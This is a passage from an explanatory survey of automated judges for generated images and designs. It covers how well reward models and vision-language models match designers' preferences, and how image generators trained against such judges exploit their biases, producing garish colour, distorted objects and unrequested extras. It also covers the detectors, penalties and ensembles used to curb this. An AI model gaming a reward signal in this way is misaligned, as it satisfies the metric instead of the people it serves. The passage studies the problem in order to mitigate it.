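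Zhu and colleagues used the cycles to check whether the designers fell into groups with incompatible tastes. If five designers ranked four designs at random, about 21% of prompts would have a cycle. Cycles were less common than that for all nine criteria, although the difference was statistically clear for only four. The team concluded that the designers share a weak common taste and don't form such groups.

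That conclusion goes too far. If three designers share one consistent ranking and the other two share a different one, the three win every vote and a cycle cannot occur. The positive τ values make two groups with completely opposite tastes unlikely, but two groups with partly different tastes could fit the data.

### Existing judges on the same designs

Zhu and colleagues tested nine judges. The best, HPSv2.1, agreed with the majority of designers on 54.3% of pairs, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B with 53.9%. PickScore reached 52.2% and the LAION predictor 49.9%. For text accuracy, the LAION predictor, which is not given the brief, scored only 41.1%.

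Using a larger VLM made almost no difference to the overall score. After the images were swapped, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the same position on 78% of pairs and the 32B version on 46%, so the larger model gave more usable verdicts. But its usable verdicts were less accurate. When a model chose the same image in both orders, the 4B model was right 63% of the time and the 32B model 57%.

All six VLMs in this test were open models with at most 33 billion parameters. GPT-5 did far better than the reward models on posters, so stronger VLMs might also do better here.

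The comparison with people also needs care, because each designer's own vote helped to decide the right answer. Zhu and colleagues put a single designer's accuracy at 74.1%, which would leave the best existing judge 20 points behind, but they calculated this figure as the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority. Five people tossing coins would score about 69% by that method.

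A fairer test compares each designer with the other four. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, 36.1% split 4–1 and 46.6% split 3–2. If a tie among the other four counts as half right, a designer's expected accuracy is

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 60%

The last factor is low because, when five designers split 3–2, a designer in the majority faces a 2–2 tie among the other four, and a designer in the minority is outvoted 3–1. The best existing judge is therefore about 6 points behind a typical designer, not 20.

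The team also trained a small scorer on the designers' choices. It was right on 61.1% of pairs when it compared the two images directly, and 58.3% when it scored each one separately. The team picked the best of several versions using the same test pairs, so 61.1% is probably slightly too high. Even this version was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed.

### Predicting one designer's choices

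In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written as code. Any two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25. If designers differ this much, a judge could instead learn one person's taste.

Agreement varied by type of screen, averaging 72% for forms, which have a clear purpose and structure, but only 54% to 57% for login pages, camera screens and media players.

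Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information in one view. They also disagreed about light and dark themes, decorative pictures, and whether one main button should dominate. These are differences in priorities, so more careful inspection wouldn't resolve them.

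Peng and colleagues then compared personal judges with pooled ones. They fine-tuned UIClip, a version of CLIP built to score interfaces, on either one designer's choices or everyone's. They gave the VLMs no extra training, only eight similar examples labelled with either that designer's choices or the group's average. The table shows how often each judge predicted an individual designer's choice.

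| Judge | That designer's choices | Everyone's choices | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | 60.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.8% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 56.2% | 53.7% |

Personal data helped every judge, and the personal UIClip did better than the pooled one despite using a twentieth of the training data. The gain was still under 3 points, similar to the small advantage of personalised scoring for ordinary images. The test covers few designs because it used the same 120 pairs for all 20 designers. Two designers agreed 62.4% of the time, so asking another designer would have worked slightly better than any of these judges.

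Interfaces also have faults that are less a matter of taste, such as inconsistent content. Mao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, wrote 2,000 questions about such problems in real app screens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.5% correctly, and a specially trained model answered 79.6% correctly. A specialised judge may therefore improve more by learning to diagnose faults than by learning one person's taste.

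### Scores for whole projects

A design project often involves several files that have to fit together, such as a logo, packaging and a slide deck. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Design Anything, a system that lets a language model carry out such a project. The paper compared it with three other systems on 228 tasks, from brand identity to architecture.

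Twelve professional designers compared complete sets of files for 185 of the tasks without knowing which system had made them. They made 1,019 judgments, each time choosing the set they would rather hand to the client. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgments gave each system's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival.

A VLM used a checklist to score the images one at a time for aesthetics. Ren and colleagues then multiplied each system's average score by the share of requested files it had delivered. Dividing the result by that share gives the average score for the images themselves, shown in the second column.

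| System and language model | Aesthetics as published | Aesthetics of the images alone | Consistency across the set | Designer preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Anything, GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.5 | 90.9 | 87.7 | 74.0% |
| Design Anything, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 60.7% |
| JarvisHub, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.2 | 91.6 | 65.4 | 49.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 44.4% |
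| OpenDesign, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.3 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 21.8% |

JarvisHub ranks last on the published aesthetic score, but designers placed it third, far ahead of OpenDesign. Its score is low because it delivered only 87.6% of the requested files. The images it did deliver had the highest average score. Design Anything with GPT-5.6 Sol came first in both rankings.

Small gaps in the score could also correspond to large differences in preference. Codex was 0.6 points behind Design Anything on aesthetics when both used the same language model, yet designers chose Design Anything's set in 70% of direct comparisons. This is probably partly because Design Anything followed the brief better. It met 92.5% of the factual requirements, such as names and dimensions, while Codex met 78.1%. Following the brief can't fully explain designers' preferences, though, because they preferred JarvisHub to OpenDesign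 even though JarvisHub met slightly fewer requirements.

Ren and colleagues hadn't checked the aesthetics judge against designers, but they had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the images from 15 tasks for three of the systems. Both judges put OpenDesign below the other two, but their scores for individual tasks correlated at only 0.37 to 0.60.

The judge measured consistency well. It assessed whether the files in a set shared features such as colours and typography, and it gave the same answer as two designers on 92% of the items on which those designers agreed. But OpenDesign had the second-highest consistency score and was the least preferred system, so consistency didn't decide which set designers would hand to a client.

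## What happens when a generator is trained to please the judge?

The judge's score rises, and at first the images often improve too. With longer training, the generator produces more of whatever the judge overrates, such as garish colour, invented detail, or malformed objects that the judge fails to penalise. Developers can slow this reward hacking by limiting how far the generator drifts from its original version and by combining judges with different weaknesses. A recipe that Arena published in October 2026 does both, and voters preferred the resulting images to those of the original generators.

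### One round of training

Ban and colleagues, who developed Arena's recipe, trained FLUX.2 [dev] in rounds. In each round, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the judges scored all 1,152. The training program compared each image's score with the average for the same prompt, so that an image couldn't gain just because its prompt was easy, and turned the result into a weight between 0 and 1. Images with weights above 0.5 moved the generator towards making similar images, and those with lower weights moved it away. The next round started with the adjusted generator.

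A run generated 172,800 images over 150 rounds. With about 18 checklist questions per prompt, that meant up to 3.1 million questions for the grader. To save time, the team trained on small images made in 10 denoising steps instead of the generator's usual 50.

Many other teams use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *GARDO* (2025) describes in detail. GRPO also compares each image with others for the same prompt, and it restrains changes to the generator in two ways. The first is clipping, which removes the incentive to keep changing an image's probability once an update has changed it by more than a small fraction. The second is the KL penalty from the first section.

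### How a small bias becomes a style

For the RL goal in the first section, the best possible generator has a known form:

probability after training ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the judge's score and β is the weight on drift. Suppose 1 in 100 of a generator's images has oversaturated colour, and the judge scores those images 1 point higher than equally good ones. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an oversaturated image by e^4, or about 55, and such images become 36% of the output. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and nearly every image is oversaturated.

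Best-of-N selection does much less damage than training the generator to please the judge. With eight candidates, there is only an 8% chance that at least one is oversaturated, so the judge can pick an oversaturated image at most 8% of the time.

In practice, training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the result depends on how long training runs as well as on β. A larger β limits real improvements as much as false ones, because the formula depends only on the score.

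### What different judges teach

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, with different judges to compare the results. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and most runs lasted about 3,000 steps. The judges were HPS, a reward model; Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for things named in a text; and ORM, a VLM that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

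| Judge used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical change in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and the LAION predictor | Detector and ORM | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, LAION predictor and technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, LAION predictor and technical quality | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
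| HPS and detector | Both, by moderate amounts | No clear pattern | Still oversaturated |

The team used PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward only to monitor the runs, and none of the three improved steadily with any judge. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

The scores that fell also come from imperfect judges, so a trade-off between scores doesn't prove reward hacking by itself. The pictures are better evidence, because with every judge, including the combination, the generator produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

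### Judges that miss distorted objects

To find out why training didn't remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. The accuracy figures in this table count a tie as half correct.

| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
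| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |

HPS did no better than guessing at telling the clean image from the distorted one, and the LAION predictor tended to score the distorted image higher. The detector and ORM were usually right when they gave the two images different scores, but they tied on more than 70% of the pairs. In RL, a tie means the generator gets no more reward for the clean image than for the distorted one.

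ArtifactReward is the team's own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the answer's probabilities as the score:

score = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The team used about 200 labelled images to improve the question put to the VLM, and did not train the VLM itself. A language model reviewed the images that the VLM misjudged with the current question, suggested what the question was missing and wrote new versions. The team's program kept the versions that best separated clean images from distorted ones. The question started as a single vague sentence. The final version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The 80% may be slightly too high, because the team tuned the question on similar images.

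### Training with the extra judge

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter generator on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o graded the images, and the scores here are out of 100. The overall score weights the match with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1.

| Judges used in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
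|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 46.9 |
| HPS | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 42.6 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 48.8 |
| Detector | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 46.9 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 44.7 | 63.0 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| HPS and detector | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 51.6 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 47.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 52.3 |

The HPS run is a clear case of reward hacking. The images became prettier but less realistic and slightly less accurate, and their overall score fell below the original generator's. ArtifactReward raised realism by 8 to 19 points in these runs, but lowered aesthetics by 7 to 9 points when HPS was one of the judges. This was probably because it discouraged the garish colours that GPT-4o had rated as attractive.

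When HPS and the detector were already combined, the overall gain was only 0.7 points. Gains were also small on a second benchmark, which uses two specially trained judges. ArtifactReward is a good remedy for distorted objects, but these tests don't show how much people would prefer the results, because other models did the grading.

The smaller generator improved with every judge. Its overall WISE score rose from 27.8 to between 32.9 and 37.0 when it trained with a single judge, even without ArtifactReward. Apparently, a weak generator has so much to learn that even a poor judge can help it, while a stronger one can more easily get worse.

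### Newer judges and tighter brakes

Generators can also exploit newer reward models, though in different ways. Yang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5, when trained with either HPSv3 or DiT-Reward, eventually produced stiff, front-facing faces and excessive invented detail, and followed the prompt less closely. The problem appeared at a similar stage with both, so the team compared them at step 1,020. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) uses another reward model built on a generator. By step 780, the image generator trained with it had begun to add unrequested people and drift towards an animated style.

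That paper found that a KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed these exploits, as did mixing in the generator's original training task. The delay gives developers more time to stop training before the exploits appear, but they still have to recognize when to stop.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes several more refined ways to restrain the generator. GRPO-Guard fixes a fault in how clipping works for image generators, and *GARDO* adapts the penalty to uncertainty. DDRL uses a dataset to keep the generator from drifting. Its test was the largest of the three, with more than a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations.

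A better judge can also help. Adding same-image pairs to a judge's training stopped one generator from getting worse at following prompts. HPSv3++ takes the stage of training into account when it scores an image.

### Do the errors of several judges cancel out?

If one judge overrates bright pictures and another overrates dark ones, averaging their scores should cancel out the two biases. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Follow-Your-Preference* on inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of an image.

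This study used direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than RL. For each prompt, an inpainting model made 16 candidates, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The inpainting model then trained on these pairs, learning to favour the better image and avoid the worse one. Because the pairs don't change during training, the reward model never scores the stranger images that a partly trained generator might produce. But the generator can still learn the reward model's biases from the pairs.

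Shen and colleagues trained two inpainting models with nine reward models. They also built an ensemble that ranks the candidates by each reward model and averages the ranks. Ranks avoid the problem that reward models use different scales. GPT-4 graded the results:

| Judge that picked the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
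| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

HPSv2 scored images higher for bright light, vivid colour and busy compositions, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colour and simple compositions. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so training it with HPSv2 made them garish, while training it with PickScore improved them. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer images and benefited more from training with HPSv2. A reward model's bias can therefore be useful if it offsets the generator's own.

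The ensemble never came first in this table, but it was always between HPSv2 and PickScore. Its advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which judge suits the generator. It also worked better with more data. As the team added more candidates and training examples chosen by HPSv2, scores from four reward models kept rising, while GPT-4's grades eventually fell. A developer who checked only reward models would have missed the problem, because those models shared the bias.

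GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so the team also asked 30 volunteers to compare the final version of FLUX.1 Fill with the original. The volunteers preferred the final version in 45% of comparisons and the original in 15%, and called the remaining 40% a tie.

Averaging judges' scores can't correct a fault that all the judges share (see the earlier section on irrelevant features). It can also fail badly on a strong generator. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev] with a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds tests of object accuracy and lettering in some stages. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original only 29% of the time.

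### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame part of the problem on treating every prompt alike. Many methods try to minimise

loss = C − Σ w_k r_k

where the r_k are scores from several judges, the w_k are their weights, and C is a fixed target. But the highest score that a good image can earn depends on the prompt. A picture of a bare concrete wall, for instance, may never score as high for aesthetics as a sunset.

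The constant C doesn't affect training, because it doesn't depend on the image. But the loss keeps rewarding higher scores even after an image is as good as the prompt allows. The generator can then raise its score only by adding something the judge overrates.

The team's method, PG-OT, sets a target for each prompt based on images the generator can already make. It generates 50 images for the prompt and finds the Pareto front, the images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it scores at least as high with every judge and higher with at least one. In the first section's example, the plain snapshot scored 1 for instruction-following and 0.4 for aesthetic quality, and the still life scored 0.75 and 0.9. Neither beats the other, so both are on the front. Both beat an image that scores 0.7 and 0.35, so that image is not on the front.

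Training then moves the scores of beaten images towards the front. It uses optimal transport to match these scores with those on the front so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Unlike RL, this method directly calculates how changing the generator would change the judges' scores, so it needs access to the judges' internal workings.

The team started with four judges. CLIP predicted human choices with 60% accuracy, HPS with 73%, and ICT and HP with about 88%. The 88% figures may be inflated, because ICT and one of the two test datasets both come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

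A weak judge can mislead training. After 400 steps with CLIP alone, CLIP's score had risen by 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. PG-OT therefore has GPT-4o check sample images at regular intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. After this stage, only the ICT and HP judges remained, and training continued with targets taken from the generator's newest images.

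Average scores can hide reward hacking, since a large rise with one judge can outweigh falls with others. The team instead counted the images that beat the original generator's image according to every judge:

| Training | Better for ICT and HP | Better for all four judges | Worse for all four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of four judges | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
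| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT did best on all three measures, but about 80% of its images were neither better for all four judges nor worse for all four. CLIP scored its image above the original in only 43.6% of cases.

Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the weighted sum 80% of the time and to the original generator 76% of the time. They preferred it to the version trained on HP alone only 61% of the time, so much of its advantage over the other methods may come from choosing a good judge and dropping the bad ones.

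### The scores in Arena's recipe

Ban and colleagues also combine judges, but they give each one a different job.

The first is a reward model for overall preference, built on Qwen3.6-27B and trained on about 5 million votes. Visitors to Arena cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. During training, the team slightly altered the images' brightness, contrast and colour and added noise, so that the model would depend less on such surface features.

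The second is a faithfulness score from a dependency-aware checklist like DSG's. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts, and nobody checked the questions by hand. Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training.

A generator can also exploit a checklist. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preference and faithfulness alone, the generator added a solid wooden horse on the table. The extra horse makes the requested toys easier for a grader to recognise, and no item on the checklist penalises it.

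The third score, for constraints, addresses that gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 26,213 questions about what an image should leave out, such as a background that the prompt rules out. Some ask whether the image is free of any prominent object or decoration that the prompt didn't request, which would catch the extra cat that an ordinary checklist misses.

But someone who types "cat in red moccasins" probably expects the generator to invent a setting. Gemini therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score counts only for the strict ones, about 31% of the total. On 400 prompts, two of the researchers agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. Gemini did not label 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict as strict.

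Finally, detectors look for known exploits. The team examined 205 failures of a generator trained on the first three scores and found two recurring problems. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it made photographic images when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but "too photographic" is hard to judge without a reference, so the detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, in both orders.

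### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose preference scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 2, while faithfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the team simply added the two scores, an image that failed two of 20 questions would lose 0.1 points, and a barely noticeable gain of 0.2 in preference would more than offset that.

The recipe therefore normalises each score separately before adding them:

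z = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The two failed questions now subtract a full point, and the improvement in preference adds 0.1. The three normalised scores then have equal weights, but the constraint score counts only if the prompt is strict.

### Cancelling the reward for an exploit

If a detector finds an exploit, the recipe removes any positive preference score:

corrected preference = z_preference − v × max(z_preference, 0)

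Here v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A negative preference score stays unchanged, so an exploit can't raise a bad image's total.

Suppose two images for the same prompt have these normalised scores, and the prompt isn't strict:

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Exploit found | Total without the rule | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes | 2.0 | 0.5 |
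| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the rule, training would favour image A and reinforce the exploit. With it, image B wins.

Image B gets no extra points for passing the detector. If the team instead gave a point to every image that passed, A would still win by 2.0 to 1.9. The generator could then exploit the detector too, for example by leaving out all lettering to raise its total, even where a shop sign would look natural.

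The rule cancels only the preference score. If image A had a faithfulness score of 1.2, it would keep that score and still beat image B.

Each detector also applies only where it makes sense. For example, looking like a photograph isn't a fault if the prompt asks for a photograph.

### Which parts of the recipe helped

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared each trained version of FLUX.2 [dev] with the original on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no overall change. The intervals are for Gemini's verdicts. All preference scores in the table come from Arena's reward model.

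| Training | Gemini's win rate | 95% interval | GPT-5.4's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 34.0–39.2% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 48.0–53.3% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | – | 55.7% |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 58.0–63.0% | 55.6% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only (Stage 1) | 64.2% | 61.7–66.6% | 56.1% |
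| Stage 1 with extra points for passing detectors | 52.6% | 49.9–55.3% | 47.3% |
| Stage 1 with cancellation, whether or not the detector is relevant | 55.9% | 53.3–58.6% | 50.0% |
| Stage 1 with cancellation where relevant (Stage 2) | 63.5% | 60.9–66.0% | 56.7% |
| Average of two Stage 2 versions | 64.4% | 61.8–66.8% | 54.7% |
| Average of Stage 1 and Stage 2 (Stage 3) | 66.0% | 63.5–68.3% | 57.2% |

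The clearest result is that a generator needs to be trained on both preference and faithfulness. When it was trained on preference alone, the reward model's score kept rising, but the images followed their prompts less and less well. Training on faithfulness alone made the images lose detail and the requested style.

The benefit of constraints is less certain. With Gemini as the judge, the paper's text reports gains of 7.1 points for Arena's reward model and 4.9 for PickScore, but the win rates it lists imply gains of only 5.3 and 0.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gain is larger for PickScore (7.4 points) than for Arena's reward model (0.4).

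The cancellation rule worked better than extra points, by about 11 points with Gemini and 9 with GPT-5.4. But Stage 2, which uses the rule, did no better overall than Stage 1, which has no detectors. The detectors changed which prompts the generator failed on. Stage 1 clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and Stage 2 on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts. More of Stage 2's wins than Stage 1's came from clean lettering and following the prompt.

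The team averaged the two because of that difference. Both runs trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone, so the team could average the changes without further training. The average beat the original model on 56% of the prompts that only Stage 1 had lost, and on 40% of those that only Stage 2 had lost.

More votes made the reward model more useful. When Gemini judged the images, Stage 1's win rate was 53.7% with a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. But the two judges disagreed about whether Arena's votes gave a better result than PickScore. GPT-5.4 gave a win rate of 62.3% to the Stage 3 generator that used PickScore and 57.2% to the one that used Arena's much larger reward model.

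The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs, since the team ran each version only once. Gemini's figures may also be too high because it played a role in selecting the saved versions, but Stage 3 still won 60.1% of the comparisons on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that the team hadn't used for selection.

### Ideogram 4

The team then applied Stage 1 to a second generator, Ideogram 4, which is known for its lettering. Training damaged that skill, so they added a score for requested text:

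0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

If a prompt asks for "OPEN DAILY" and the image shows "OPEN DALLY", there is no exact match, the similarity might be 0.9, and one of the two words is right. The score is 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37, so the generator gets some credit for coming close.

Preference training alone was much more harmful here than it was for FLUX.2. Gemini chose the version trained this way only 27% of the time, compared with 55% for the version trained with the full Stage 1 recipe. The team saw no clear exploits in the Stage 1 images, so they didn't add detectors or continue to Stages 2 and 3.

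### Results with human voters

Arena's visitors then compared the trained generators with others in ordinary blind battles.

| Generator | Original rating | Trained rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], Stage 3 | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 69 |
| Ideogram 4, Stage 1 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | 20 |

If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gain for FLUX.2 is between about 50 and 88 points. Even the low end implies that people would choose the trained version 57% of the time. Stage 1 alone raised the rating to 1,190, so most of the gain came before the team added detectors or averaged versions. Ideogram's gain is between about 6 and 33 points, and the middle of that range implies a win rate of 53%.

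The trained Ideogram 4 had the highest rating of any open model on the 4 September 2026 leaderboard, but the leading closed models were rated much higher. By the end of November, a rating of 1,296 ranked only eleventh, according to IT之家.

These new human votes are much stronger evidence than another model's scores. However, the training prompts, the votes used to train the reward model and the final test all come from Arena's site, and most of the researchers work for Arena. The generator was therefore trained to suit the tastes of the same community that later judged it. That is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena's visitors, but other people, such as professional designers, might see a smaller improvement or none.

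The judges in the recipe aren't independent of one another either. Qwen3.6-27B is the backbone of the reward model, answers the checklist and constraint questions, and runs the detectors. If it can't detect a certain kind of malformed hand, none of the scores is likely to penalise that flaw.

The detectors cover only garbled text and unwanted photographic style, because those are the exploits the team noticed. Stage 2 clearly lost on 142 prompts where Stage 1 had not. Any new exploit among them would need its own detector and another training run.
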